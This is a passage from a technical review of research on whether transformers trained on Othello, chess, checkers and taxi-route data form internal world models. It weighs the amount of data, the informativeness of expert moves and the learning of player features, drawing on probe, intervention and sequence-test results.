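Move order could confound this comparison, since people rarely play some orders and a model trained on human games might respond to the unusual order itself. Many boards can be reached through several move orders, so averaging over them would reduce the problem. Another useful check would be to draw the random-game copy's maps with a probe deliberately weakened to get 9.4% of squares wrong. If those maps became as wide as the human-game copy's, probe error alone could explain the contrast.

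### The linear version

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu drew similar maps in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), using a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty". They flipped a disc in the board decoded by the probe, then used gradient descent to find an activation vector that the probe would decode as the altered board. They replaced the original vector with this one at a single layer. In an earlier project report, *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang suspected that the original method had to repeat the change at later layers because of its black and white labels. Baldwin also used relative labels and, in some cases, got nearly perfect results from a change at one layer.

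The maps by Hazineh and colleagues record the change in a move's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Unlike a probability, a logit doesn't automatically fall when other moves become legal. The researchers also apply the method to illegal moves. A move's logit rises when a flip would make the move legal and falls when a flip would make it illegal.

Chiu and colleagues trained only on games of random legal moves, so their maps confirm the pattern for random play but provide no evidence about human games. They call the maps a qualitative demonstration. They show three examples from layer 6 and mention that map quality varied noticeably between layers, even where the probes were about equally accurate.

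Hazineh and colleagues tested interventions quantitatively. They took a position, chose two possible next moves, A and B, and changed the network's activations after move A to match the board after move B. They then compared the network's scores with those it produced when given move B. This comparison doesn't need a list of legal moves, so it would also work for a model of human games. Averaged over 50 games, the interventions worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had almost no effect at the last two layers, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate.

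The same researchers trained smaller networks on random games. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose a legal move about 95% of the time, close to the rate of the human-game copy. A linear probe could read much of the board from the one-layer networks, but changing this internal board did not steer their predictions. Chiu and colleagues point out that the probe can only be used to change a one-layer network at its last layer, where interventions also fail in deeper networks. The failure doesn't prove that these networks ignore the board, but it does mean that a 95% legal-move rate and a readable board are not enough to show that the human-game copy uses its internal board to choose moves.

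## The view that human-game models lack data

The simplest explanation for the gap between the two copies of Othello-GPT is that the human-game copy had too few training games. It learned from about 112,400 games, while the random-game copy learned from 20 million. At 60 moves per game, that is fewer than 7 million moves against 1.2 billion. The human set is also less varied than its size suggests, because many of its games share an opening. Li and colleagues describe the difference between their datasets as "data quality vs. quantity".

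Learning to track the flips plausibly takes many examples. A new disc can trap enemy discs in up to eight directions, with up to six discs in each, so there are many patterns, some of them rare. A network trained on only a few examples of a pattern may learn a cruder rule, such as that a disc keeps its colour. Its internal board would then be right for most squares but wrong for those whose discs flip often.

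If human-game models represent the board worse only because they train on fewer games, they should do as well as random-game models when both train on the same number. A model trained on enough human games should represent the board well, and one trained on few random games should represent it badly.

### Sixteen million chess games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human-game Othello model had performed poorly because its dataset was small. Chess allows a test of this idea because far more human games are recorded in chess than in Othello. Karvonen downloaded 16 million games from the public database of the chess site Lichess, about 142 times the number of human games that Li and colleagues had for training.

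Karvonen trained one transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and another with 16 layers and 50 million. He trained both only to predict the next character in games written in standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The smaller network's moves were legal 99.6% of the time and the larger one's 99.8%. Recall of whole games can't explain this, because in a random sample of 100 games that he checked, every game had departed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn.

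His linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece in either colour, making 13 classes. He trained one set of probes on White's turns and another on Black's, which amounts to using relative labels, and tested them on 10,000 games outside the networks' training data. They were right on 99.1% of squares for the 8-layer network and 99.6% for the 16-layer one, compared with about 75% for untrained networks. The table compares these results with those of the best nonlinear probes for the two Othello models.

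| Network | Error, untrained | Error, trained | Share of the untrained error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, human games | 25.8% | 9.4% | 64% |
| Othello, random games | 26.2% | 1.7% | 94% |
| Chess, human games, 8 layers | 25.0% | 0.9% | 96% |
| Chess, human games, 16 layers | 25.3% | 0.4% | 98% |

By this measure, the chess models trained on human games do at least as well as the Othello model trained on random ones. An untrained network was too easy to beat as a baseline in Othello and may be too easy in chess, but with an error of 0.4%, nearly all of the board is almost certainly readable. That error is an average of 0.26 wrong squares per position, so at least 74% of positions must be entirely correct.

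In an earlier blog post with his first results, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen also tried a linear probe for white and black pieces on all moves together, and it reached only 86%. So relative encoding is not limited to models trained on random games, which makes it more likely that the human-game Othello model uses it too. If so, some of the contrast in the table comes from the black and white labels.

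These results refute the idea that a network needs a huge set of generated games to form a readable board. They are weaker evidence about why the human-game Othello model did badly, because Karvonen changed the game, the notation and the model along with the number of games. In chess, most moves change only two squares, and the notation gives the piece and the square it reaches, so after "Nf3" there is a knight on f3. The network mainly has to work out which square the piece left. In Othello, a single move can flip discs in several directions, and the list of moves doesn't record which discs were flipped.

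The earlier chess model by Toshniwal and colleagues suggests that this difference matters a great deal. It tracked pieces accurately with 200,000 games, fewer than twice as many as the human-game Othello model had, but its notation gave both squares of each move, so keeping the board up to date took little more than moving a label from one square to another. Karvonen's notation is harder than that and easier than Othello's. He reports no model trained on a small set of chess games and none trained on random ones, so his experiment can't separate the effect of having more games from the effect of switching to chess. (Later work, including *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), trained chess models on random and human sets of equal size.)

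### Removing a piece from the internal board

Li and colleagues published no intervention results for their human-game model, but Karvonen did intervene on his chess models. To delete a pawn on c2 from the network's internal board, he subtracted a multiple of the linear probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. He did this at four consecutive layers of the smaller network and at every second layer in the middle of the larger one. Nanda and colleagues had used a similar method in Othello, adding probe directions to the activations.

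He tested this on 5,000 positions. In each, he had the model predict a move. He then deleted the piece that move would use from the real board and from the activations, but left the text of the game unchanged. Finally, he sampled five moves from the model and counted how many were legal.

| Network | Legal on the original board | Legal on the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, unchanged | 99.8% | 41.0% |
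| 8 layers, piece subtracted | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, unchanged | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, piece subtracted | 85.4% | 92.0% |

About 41% of the unchanged networks' moves are legal on the altered board, because the networks often move the piece that is no longer there. An intervention that only discouraged moves by that piece could raise this figure considerably without making the network treat the square as empty. The fall in legal moves on the original board is better evidence that the network treats the square as empty. In the larger network, 92.0% of moves were legal on the altered board and 85.4% on the original one, so at least 6.6% of all moves were legal only with the piece gone. Such moves have to land on the empty square or pass through it. In Karvonen's example, a queen on d3 moves to c2 after he deletes the pawn there.

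The method is imprecise, since deleting the c2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the internal board. Karvonen also searched for the best multiple in each position and got legal moves about 98% of the time, but this is an upper limit because the multiples were chosen by checking whether the moves were legal. When only one layer of the smaller network was changed, a middle layer worked best, with 85.5% of moves legal. Changing the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than no intervention, which resembles what Hazineh and colleagues found in Othello.

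A chess model trained on human games uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves. The same activations also encode an estimate of the players' skill, so learning features of human play doesn't necessarily prevent a model from representing the board.

### Games generated by a chess engine

The blog post includes a comparison that the later paper leaves out. Karvonen had the engine Stockfish play 5 million games as White at a rating of 3200, against versions of itself rated from 1300 to 3200. (*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* puts this dataset at 8 million games.) He trained one 16-layer network on these games and another on the Lichess games, each for 60 billion characters.

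| Training games | Squares correct | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 70.6% | 0% |
| Lichess | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Stockfish | 99.2% | 99.7% |

The Stockfish model did slightly better at tracking the board and slightly worse on legal moves, but both differences are too small to support a conclusion. For the 16-layer Lichess network, the post reports 98.6% and the paper 99.6%, so measurement details can shift the result by more than the 0.6 points between the two kinds of games. Karvonen also mentions, in a comment under *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, that he added a small share of games against an opponent that moved at random, so not all the play in the Stockfish set was purposeful.

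The comparison does address one of the two differences between the Othello datasets, which is whether a program or people chose the moves. With millions of games of purposeful play, this makes almost no difference to how well probes recover the board. Being generated by a program is therefore unlikely to be what made the random Othello games useful. Their randomness could still matter, but the post has no model trained on random play to compare. Karvonen's model page, *chess llms*, also lists networks trained on games by stronger Lichess players and on an even mix of Lichess and Stockfish games, but the post's table has no probe results for them.

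### Few human games in checkers

*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) used 22,607 checkers games between people and 16 million games of random legal moves. This ratio, about 1 to 700, is even more lopsided than in the original Othello work. If the quality of a model's internal board depended mainly on the number of games, the model trained on random play should have had a much better one.

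The networks had up to 8 layers and read the games character by character, in a notation that gives the start and end square of each move ("10-15", or "15x22" for a capture). Linear probes classified the 32 squares in use as "mine", "yours" or "empty", without distinguishing kings from ordinary pieces. These are the accuracies for the 8-layer networks:

| Layer | Untrained | Human games | Random games |
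|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 78.3% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 75.1% | 80.2% | 74.1% |
| 3 | 75.4% | 80.6% | 74.9% |
| 4 | 75.5% | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| 6 | 75.6% | 85.3% | 87.2% |
| 7 | 75.6% | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 75.7% | 84.8% | 83.5% |

The best layers differ by only 0.6 points. Both are poor by the standards of chess, with about four of the 32 squares wrong per position. In both cases, training removed less than half of the untrained network's error.

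The random-play model had clearly gone wrong somewhere, so its result is not good evidence against the importance of quantity. When Joshi and colleagues generated 100 games with the human-game model, they counted 4,808 legal moves before the first errors. With the random-play model, the count stayed at around 100 even after 600,000 training steps, which would be about one legal move per game. Black has only seven possible first moves in checkers, and 16 million games should be more than enough to learn them, so the cause is probably a fault in the training or in how the researchers prepared or generated the games. They write that they could not get this model to produce valid games and name larger networks as a next step.

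The human-game model's result is doubtful for a different reason, which is that the network could have memorised much of its training data. It had 25 million parameters and trained on only 22,607 human games. Training ran for 600,000 steps of 100 sequences each, so if a sequence holds about one game, the network would have seen each human game roughly 2,700 times, compared with about four times for each random game. It could then have produced legal moves by repeating memorised games, without having learned the rules. The paper mentions no check like Karvonen's for whether the generated games occurred in the training set. The checkers results therefore provide little evidence either way on whether human-game models do worse because they have less data.

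### Equal numbers of Othello games

The most direct evidence comes from Othello itself. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language-model architectures on subsets of both original datasets. They set aside the last 20,000 games of each dataset for validation and testing, which leaves about 112,600 human games and 23.8 million random ones. The table shows the percentage of top predicted moves that were illegal, for the versions not pretrained on language.

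| Model | Human, 20,000 | Human, all | Random, 20,000 | Random, 200,000 | Random, 2 million | Random, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17.7 | 5.6 | 26.8 | 13.6 | 10.4 | <0.1 |
| BART | 16.6 | 4.7 | 31.7 | 14.2 | 16.3 | <0.1 |
| T5 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 28.7 | 15.7 | 10.1 | <0.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 23.7 | 21.2 | 7.7 | <0.1 |
| LLaMA-2 | 16.5 | 5.7 | 35.4 | 16.9 | 10.2 | <0.1 |
| Mistral | 14.8 | 4.2 | 34.4 | 17.7 | 8.3 | <0.1 |
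| Qwen2.5 | 17.3 | 5.5 | 37.8 | 20.1 | 9.2 | <0.1 |

When trained on the full sets, GPT-2 has an error rate of 5.6% with human games and under 0.1% with random games, close to the 5.17% and 0.01% that Li and colleagues found. But with 20,000 games of each kind, every model makes fewer errors when trained on human games. The same is true when Yuan and Søgaard start from models already trained on language. Every model also makes more errors when trained on 2 million random games than on the full human set, even though the random set is about 18 times as large. The random-play model's near-zero error rate in the original study therefore depended on a very large number of games.

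More human games might also have helped. GPT-2's error on human games fell from 17.7% to 5.6% as the training data grew from 20,000 games to the full set, with no sign of levelling off. Flan-T5 improved much less, from 4.8% to 3.6%, so the trend differs between architectures.

Some of the figures look unstable. BART got worse when the number of random games it trained on grew from 200,000 to 2 million, and all seven models then dropped from around 10% to almost zero on the full set. Yuan and Søgaard report no spread over repeated runs. They say only that training used default settings, so models with more games may also have had more training steps. For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, they trained only small added sets of weights, called LoRA adapters, and kept the rest fixed. They don't explain how this worked for versions without language training, whose fixed weights would presumably be random. The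 results for GPT-2, BART and T5 are easier to interpret.

A larger problem is that each model was tested on its own kind of game, and human games may be an easier test. Suppose a position has ten legal moves. In randomly generated games, each is played with probability 0.1, so a model that mistakenly gives an illegal move 0.11 can rank it first and fail the test. If people choose one of the ten moves half the time, a model of human play can make the same mistake and still rank a legal move first. Human test games also repeat familiar openings, in which a model can predict a common move without working out the board. The lower error rates at 20,000 games therefore don't show that models learn the rules faster from human games.

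Testing both models on both kinds of games would address this, but the paper doesn't do so. For chess, *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides a suitable benchmark. It tests how well a model tracks the board from human games, and includes a set of uniformly random legal games to show whether that tracking holds up outside human play. But testing both models' legal moves this way wouldn't show how well each represents the board. Yuan and Søgaard trained no board probes, so they can't show whether a random-play model trained on about 112,000 games would represent the board as inaccurately as the human-game copy does.

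The models also had to produce two moves in a row. GPT-2's error rate rose to 28.1% with the full human dataset and 5.2% with the full random one. The 5.2% is hard to explain, because a legal move leads to another ordinary position of random play, where the model should again be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The procedure for generating two moves probably adds errors of its own, so these results are weak evidence about the difference between the datasets.

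### Comparing representations between models

Instead of probing for the board, Yuan and Søgaard asked whether different architectures arrive at similar internal representations. They fed the same games to two models, took the activations F₁ and F₂ from the last layer of each, and looked for the matrix W that best maps one set onto the other:

W* = argmin ‖W F₁ − F₂‖

The supervised version starts from pairs of vectors that the two models produce at the same step of the same game, taken from 1,000 games. The unsupervised version works without these pairs. A second network is trained to distinguish the mapped vectors of one model from the vectors of the other, and W is adjusted until the network can no longer do so. In both versions, a further procedure refines the mapping. The score is the average cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and their targets, which is 100% if they point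 in exactly the same directions.

Yuan and Søgaard compared seven pairs of models, all trained on 20,000 games. With supervision, the similarity ranged from 69% to 90% for human games and from 74% to 93% for random ones, with averages of 82.3% and 81.9%. Without supervision, the averages were 82.3% for human games and 84.3% for random ones. With equal numbers of games, models of human play agree with one another about as much as models of random play do, as one would expect if the amount of data caused the original gap.

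However, the agreement isn't necessarily about the board. The last layer's activations are close to the final move prediction, so two models can be similar there because they predict similar moves, or because both encode which squares are full. The paper gives no score for untrained networks to show how much similarity the input alone would produce. LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, trained on 20,000 random games, reached a supervised similarity of 80.1% while choosing illegal moves more than a third of the time. So two models can be this similar without having learned the rules well, and the score doesn't show whether either model has the disc colours right.

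## The view that expert moves hide the rules

The data-size explanation attributes the gap between the two Othello models to the number of games. A rival explanation is that each human game contains less information about the rules. In random games any legal move may come next, so the games together show all the legal moves. Good players choose only a few of the legal moves in a position. Bad legal moves hardly ever appear in the record and illegal moves never do, so a model that learns from frequencies has little basis for distinguishing them.

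The lower error rates that Yuan and Søgaard found with small sets of human games don't count against this view, because they measure only the model's top prediction. A model should learn least from human games about whether unpopular moves are legal.

### Why rare moves matter so little to the loss

Suppose the training games continue a certain position with move a with probability q(a), and the model gives that move probability p(a). The average cross-entropy in the position is

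−Σ q(a) ln p(a) = −Σ q(a) ln q(a) + Σ q(a) ln(q(a)/p(a))

The first term on the right depends only on the games. The second is never negative and equals zero only when p matches q. With n legal moves and random play, q is 1/n for every legal move and 0 for everything else, so a model must identify exactly the legal moves to reach the lowest possible loss. With human play, the ideal probability of a legal move that nobody chooses is 0, the same as for an illegal move.

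Now suppose a position has ten legal moves and the model almost rules one of them out, giving it a probability of ε = 0.0001 and raising the others in proportion. If q is that move's true probability, the loss rises by

q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

The table compares random play with a position where people choose one move 90% of the time and split the remaining 10% equally among the other nine. Losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

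| | Ten equally likely moves | One move at 90%, nine sharing 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of the neglected move | 0.100 | 0.011 |
| Loss of a perfect model | 2.303 | 0.545 |
| Loss after neglecting the move | 2.899 | 0.586 |
| Increase | 0.596 | 0.041 |

The same mistake raises the loss about 14 times as much in random games. If the model instead neglected the move that people choose 90% of the time, the loss would rise by almost 8 nats. A model therefore learns the legality of popular moves very well from human games. It should be good at working out when a corner is available, and worse at working out when the square diagonally next to it is.

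A similar calculation shows how much a model gains by working out legality at all. Suppose b2, one of those diagonal squares, is legal in half of all positions. A model that ignored the discs could always give b2 its average probability. In random games with ten legal moves per position, b2 has a probability of 0.1 when it is legal and 0 when it isn't, so the model would guess 0.05, and its loss would be 0.036 nats per position higher than if it knew when b2 was legal. If people play b2 in one of every thousand positions where it is legal, the model would guess 0.0005, and its loss would be 0.00035 nats higher, about a hundredth as much.

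The same argument applies to what the network learns about the board. The discs that decide whether b2 is legal have a large effect on the loss in random games but a tiny one in human games, so training on human games does less to make the network track them. This difference is smaller if people's choice among the other moves depends on the same discs, because predicting those choices also requires tracking them.

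*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* goes further, concluding that a model trained by next-token prediction on high-quality chess games cannot distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones. This conclusion is too strong. People do sometimes play bad moves, and a network can apply a pattern learned from positions where a move is good to positions where it is bad. In Othello, for example, a line of trapped discs flips the same way whether the new disc lands in a corner, which is usually a good move, or beside one, which is usually a bad move. Karvonen's chess models rarely produced an illegal move, though they were trained only on human games. Human games may make the rules harder to learn, but in chess they evidently don't hide them completely.

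### Board facts that don't affect the choice

A commenter on Nanda's post made the related argument that, in the limit of training, a model trained to win needs only the facts about the board that affect the best move. The commenter imagined a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first turn. A perfect player would learn to press the button without learning anything about discs. Chess endgame databases are a real example, since they contain perfect moves but no recognisable chess concepts. On this view, the human-game Othello model had already discarded much of its world model because good play didn't require it.

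A second commenter doubted that this limit matters in practice, because developers usually stop training large models well before they converge, and because many different networks can produce the same perfect play, some using a full board and others using rules of thumb. The first commenter partly agreed, and expected most models outside simple problems like Othello to keep traces of what they had learned about the world. A large general model has room for knowledge it rarely uses, but a small model distilled from it for one task probably wouldn't keep it.

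Neither side's argument applies very well to the Othello model trained on human games. Its training did not reward winning, and it started from random weights, so it never had a complete representation of the board to discard. It also had to predict people's mistakes, which may depend on discs that a perfect player could ignore. The loss calculation still supports the weaker claim that training does little to make the network learn facts with almost no effect on its predictions.

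### Positions that people rarely reach

Random games also reach a wider range of positions than expert games do. The training loss is averaged only over positions that occur in the games, so a network trained on expert games may lack training on how discs flip in unusual arrangements, even if it could learn every legal move in familiar ones.

The positions a dataset covers can vary separately from how its moves are chosen. In Yamana's Othello games, two engines take over after a random opening, which combines unusual positions with purposeful moves. For chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* does the reverse by keeping the positions from human games but training on all the legal moves in each. The two original Othello datasets differ in both respects.

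The chess experiments also provide some evidence that coverage matters. One model, trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, played Black against an opponent that chose random legal moves. The model made an error, either choosing an illegal move or wrongly predicting the end of the game, in 10.7% of games that began with ten moves from the training data and 49.5% of games that began with 60 random moves. András Balogh and Márk Jelasity, who ran the experiment, suspect that the model looks reliable in ordinary games because its own moves keep leading back to familiar positions. The longer openings also put the model later in the game, where tracking the board may be harder for other reasons, but the error rate was already 24.4% after 20 random moves.

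### Tests that compare whole sequences

A model with such gaps can do well when researchers check its predictions one move at a time on ordinary games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed tests that check predictions more than one move ahead. The tests apply to any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In Othello, a state consists of the discs on the board and the player to move.

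They illustrate the problem with a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board. But if the columns are 1,000 discs high, each can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs. No column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of the possible states, and in those states every move the model predicts is legal.

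Gaps in what the model has learned show up only over several moves. Suppose the first column has room for three more discs on one board and four on another, and no column is full on either. The legal next moves are the same on both boards, but a sequence of four discs in the first column is legal only on the second. A test of single moves would miss this difference in almost every position. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if its possible next moves are exactly the legal ones after every sequence, but being right 99% of the time does not guarantee this.

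The first measure is sequence compression. If two lists of moves lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. In Othello, f5 f6 e6 and e6 f6 f5 produce the same board, and White can play f4 after either. A model that allows f4 after the first list but excludes it after the second makes a compression error.

The second is sequence distinction. If two move lists lead to different states, some continuation must be legal after one and illegal after the other, and the model should allow it only where it is legal. The lists f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 and e6 f4 e3 f6 f5 leave discs of different colors on f5, and White can play c5 only after the first. A model that allows c5 after both fails to distinguish the boards. Distinction recall is the share of these true differences that the model reproduces, and distinction precision is the share of the model's own differences that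 are true.

A trained network gives every move some positive probability, so the researchers counted a continuation as allowed only if the model gave each of its moves a probability above 0.01. To test compression in Othello, they simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two different games had reached. For a pair of move lists leading to the same board, they generated 30 continuations from the model after one list and checked whether the model also allowed them after the other. The pair failed if any move fell below the threshold.

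### Results for the two Othello models

Vafa and colleagues ran 1,000 samples of each test on the networks that Li and colleagues had released. The standard errors are at most 0.01.

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Human games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect model of the rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

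The random-game model scores close to perfect on all three tests. The human-game model does no better than an untrained network on compression, and its recall is only 13 points higher than that network's. The paper says that earlier measures made the two models look similar. That is hard to reconcile with the illegal-move rates and probe errors that Li and colleagues had published, which already showed a difference, though the new tests make it look much larger.

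Another test plays the model's top move at each turn but sometimes replaces it with another legal move, called a detour. A random detour can be any legal move, while an adversarial detour is the legal move the model ranks lowest. The table shows the share of games with no illegal moves at each detour probability.

| Model and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games, random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
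| Human games, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random games, random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random games, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

In the 1% column, a 60-move game has a 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, chance of containing no detour. If the model made only legal moves in all of those games, it did so in only about a quarter of the games with a random detour and about a third of those with an adversarial one. These shares are rough because the original figures have standard errors of 0.05, but one or two forced moves were usually enough to make the human-game model fail later on.

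The perfect score without detours may come from a single game, because a model that always plays its top move from the start produces the same game every time. On games between people, the same model ranks an illegal move first about 5% of the time. If such errors were independent, only about 4% of 60-move games would have none.

### Taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern outside games. They trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". One network learned from the shortest route for each trip, another from shortest routes under randomly simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. The shortest routes resemble expert moves, since they show one good turn where several are legal.

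| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time on routes like those in their training data. But when adversarial detours replaced 75% of the turns, the random-walk network completed about half its routes legally, and the other two completed none.

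Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, tested whether these networks represent the map internally. They averaged the activations at each intersection and identified the taxi's position by finding the nearest average. In the random-walk network, this worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. In the networks trained on shortest routes, it worked that often for 12.7% of intersections without traffic and 17.1% with traffic. This suggests purposeful data can affect the internal map as well as the predictions.

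However, the size of that difference depends on how one reads the activations. A linear probe by Vafa and colleagues recovered the current intersection in 91% and 92% of examples for the two shortest-route networks, and in 99% for the random-walk network. The activations of all three evidently contain much of the position information, but in the shortest-route networks it takes a form that simple averages don't capture.

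### What the threshold does to unlikely legal moves

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* calls the probability threshold "ad hoc", and in Othello it clearly favours the random-game model. Only 60 squares are playable, so a perfect model of random play never gives a legal move a probability below 1/60, or about 0.017. All legal moves therefore pass the threshold of 0.01, and all illegal ones fail it. A perfect model of human play can give legal moves probabilities below the threshold. If people choose one of ten legal moves 95% of the time and split the rest equally, each of the other nine has a probability of about 0.006. The test would then count those nine moves as illegal, although the model made no mistake about the board or the players.

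This can lower distinction recall considerably, because the test samples from all legal continuations, including many that people would almost never play. A recall of 0.27 therefore doesn't mean that the human-game model confuses three-quarters of the boards it sees. Distinction precision can also fall, because if a legal move has a probability of 0.011 on one board and 0.009 on another, the model counts as having drawn a distinction between them that the rules don't support.

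The threshold can't explain the compression score so easily. If people's choices depended only on the board, a perfect model of those choices would give the same probabilities after both lists of moves and pass at any threshold. But the order of the moves may be evidence about the players. Strong players might favor one order and beginners another, and the two groups would then continue differently from the same board. A good model of human play should use that information, and the compression test would count this as an error.

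In the taxi experiments, the random-walk network's scores depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.1, it scored 0.16 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall. At 0.000001, it scored 0.99 on compression and 0.11 on distinction recall, and its recall was lower than that of either shortest-route network. It still had the best compression and distinction precision at every threshold tested. Vafa and colleagues report Othello results only at 0.01, so it is unknown how much the human-game model's scores would change at other thresholds.

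The detour test avoids this problem because it needs no threshold. A game fails only if the model's top move is illegal, so the model can pass without assigning high probability to bad moves. This makes the test better evidence that the human-game model has trouble with the rules in unfamiliar positions. But it doesn't distinguish the loss argument from the coverage explanation, since every forced move can also lead to a position that is rare in human games.

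### Failing a test with the right board

Compression is a very strict test even apart from the threshold. If the two lists of moves come from early in the game, 30 continuations of about 50 moves each require some 1,500 checks, and the pair fails if any one check fails. If each check failed independently with a chance of 0.4%, only about one pair in 400 would pass, and the score would round to 0.00. The difference between the models is still very large, since the random-game model's score of 0.98 implies a failure rate of only about one in 75,000 checks. But a score of 0.00 doesn't show that the human-game model treats two routes to the same board as unrelated.

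Beckmann and colleagues showed this with the random-walk taxi network, using 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection with the same destination. Of these, 94 failed the compression test, yet the activations identified the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair. The network represented the correct position when the test began and made its errors during the continuations.

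To check this, they kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four turns away and 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 turns away. Illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand between these two ranges. The activations still gave the correct starting position for both routes in 99.8% of cases. At least in this network, a low compression score mostly reflected how often it failed to track its position on a long trip.

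Even here, gaps in the random training data may be part of the reason. In another test with randomly chosen trips, the errors were concentrated in situations that the training routes almost never contained, where the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination.

The same check would be simple in Othello: one could give the human-game model two move lists that lead to the same board and compare the boards a probe reads after each. If the two readings matched, the compression failures would have to arise later in the game or in the step from board to move. If they differed, the failures would come from how the model tracks discs. Vafa and colleagues drew their Othello boards from simulated random games, so repeating the test with move lists from human games could show how much of the failure comes from unfamiliar openings.

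### The amount of data again

The two Othello models in these tests also differ greatly in how many games they were trained on, and a model trained on too few games to track flips reliably would also fail after a forced move. Results from the chess model trained on 16 million Lichess games suggest that the number of games matters. Against an opponent that moved at random, so that half of all moves were arbitrary, the chess model avoided errors in 89% of games that began with familiar openings. The human-game Othello model did so in only 1% of games when half of all moves were random detours. Chess is a different game and the chess model was larger, but its result shows that a model trained on human games need not be this fragile.

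The taxi networks are evidence in the other direction. The network trained on routes with simulated traffic had about ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and 17 times as many parameters, but it scored about the same. The random-walk network had the same architecture as the one with traffic and only three times as many routes, but it did far better. The number of routes alone does not easily explain this. Routes that always head for the destination may leave out much of the map, which would explain the difference.

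The comparison is imperfect because many of the routes with traffic are variations on the same trips and add less new information than their number suggests. Adding more routes of the same kind would do little to improve coverage. A similar experiment for Othello would run the detour test on a model trained on only as many random games as there are human games. If that model failed as often as the human-game model, the failures under forced moves would be due to a shortage of games. If it kept to legal moves much more often, the difference would have to come from the moves people choose or the positions they reach.

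## The view that purposeful games teach additional features

Training on too few games, or on moves that make the rules hard to infer, would make the human-game copy of Othello-GPT a poorer version of the random-game copy. The human-game copy may also have learned different features. People's plans, habits and skill levels help predict their next moves, so a network trained on their games should develop features that would not help it predict random games. These features might take up dimensions or layers that the random-game copy uses to represent the board. Li and colleagues lean towards this view when they attribute the human-game copy's wide saliency maps to strategy.

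### What earlier moves reveal about the players

In random play, the position fixes the probability of every next move, so a network that represents the board correctly gains nothing more from the earlier moves. In human games, the earlier moves are also evidence about the players. Suppose strong players choose a certain move 80% of the time and weak players 30%, and each group supplies half of the training games. A model that can't tell the groups apart does best by giving the move a probability of 55%, and its average loss from predicting whether a player chooses the move is 0.688 nats. Telling the groups apart lowers that loss to 0.556 nats. This gain of 0.13 nats is almost 400 times the gain in the earlier example, where a model of human play learned when the unpopular move b2 is legal.

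Real chess games show the same effect. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested how often several networks predicted the move a person played. Some were from the original Maia, a set of networks each trained on games by players in a narrow rating range. Another, Leela, learned from games against itself. The table shows the results.

| Network | Lowest-rated group of players | Highest-rated group |
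|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1100 | 51.5% | 45.9% |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1900 | 48.5% | 53.2% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 47.8% |

Each Maia network predicts moves more accurately for players like those it learned from, so knowing a player's strength improves accuracy by several percentage points. Leela plays far better than either Maia network but predicts human moves less accurately, except that it predicts the strongest players' moves better than the 1100 network does. Human games evidently contain information about people's choices that a network doesn't get just by playing well.

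### Reading skill from a chess model

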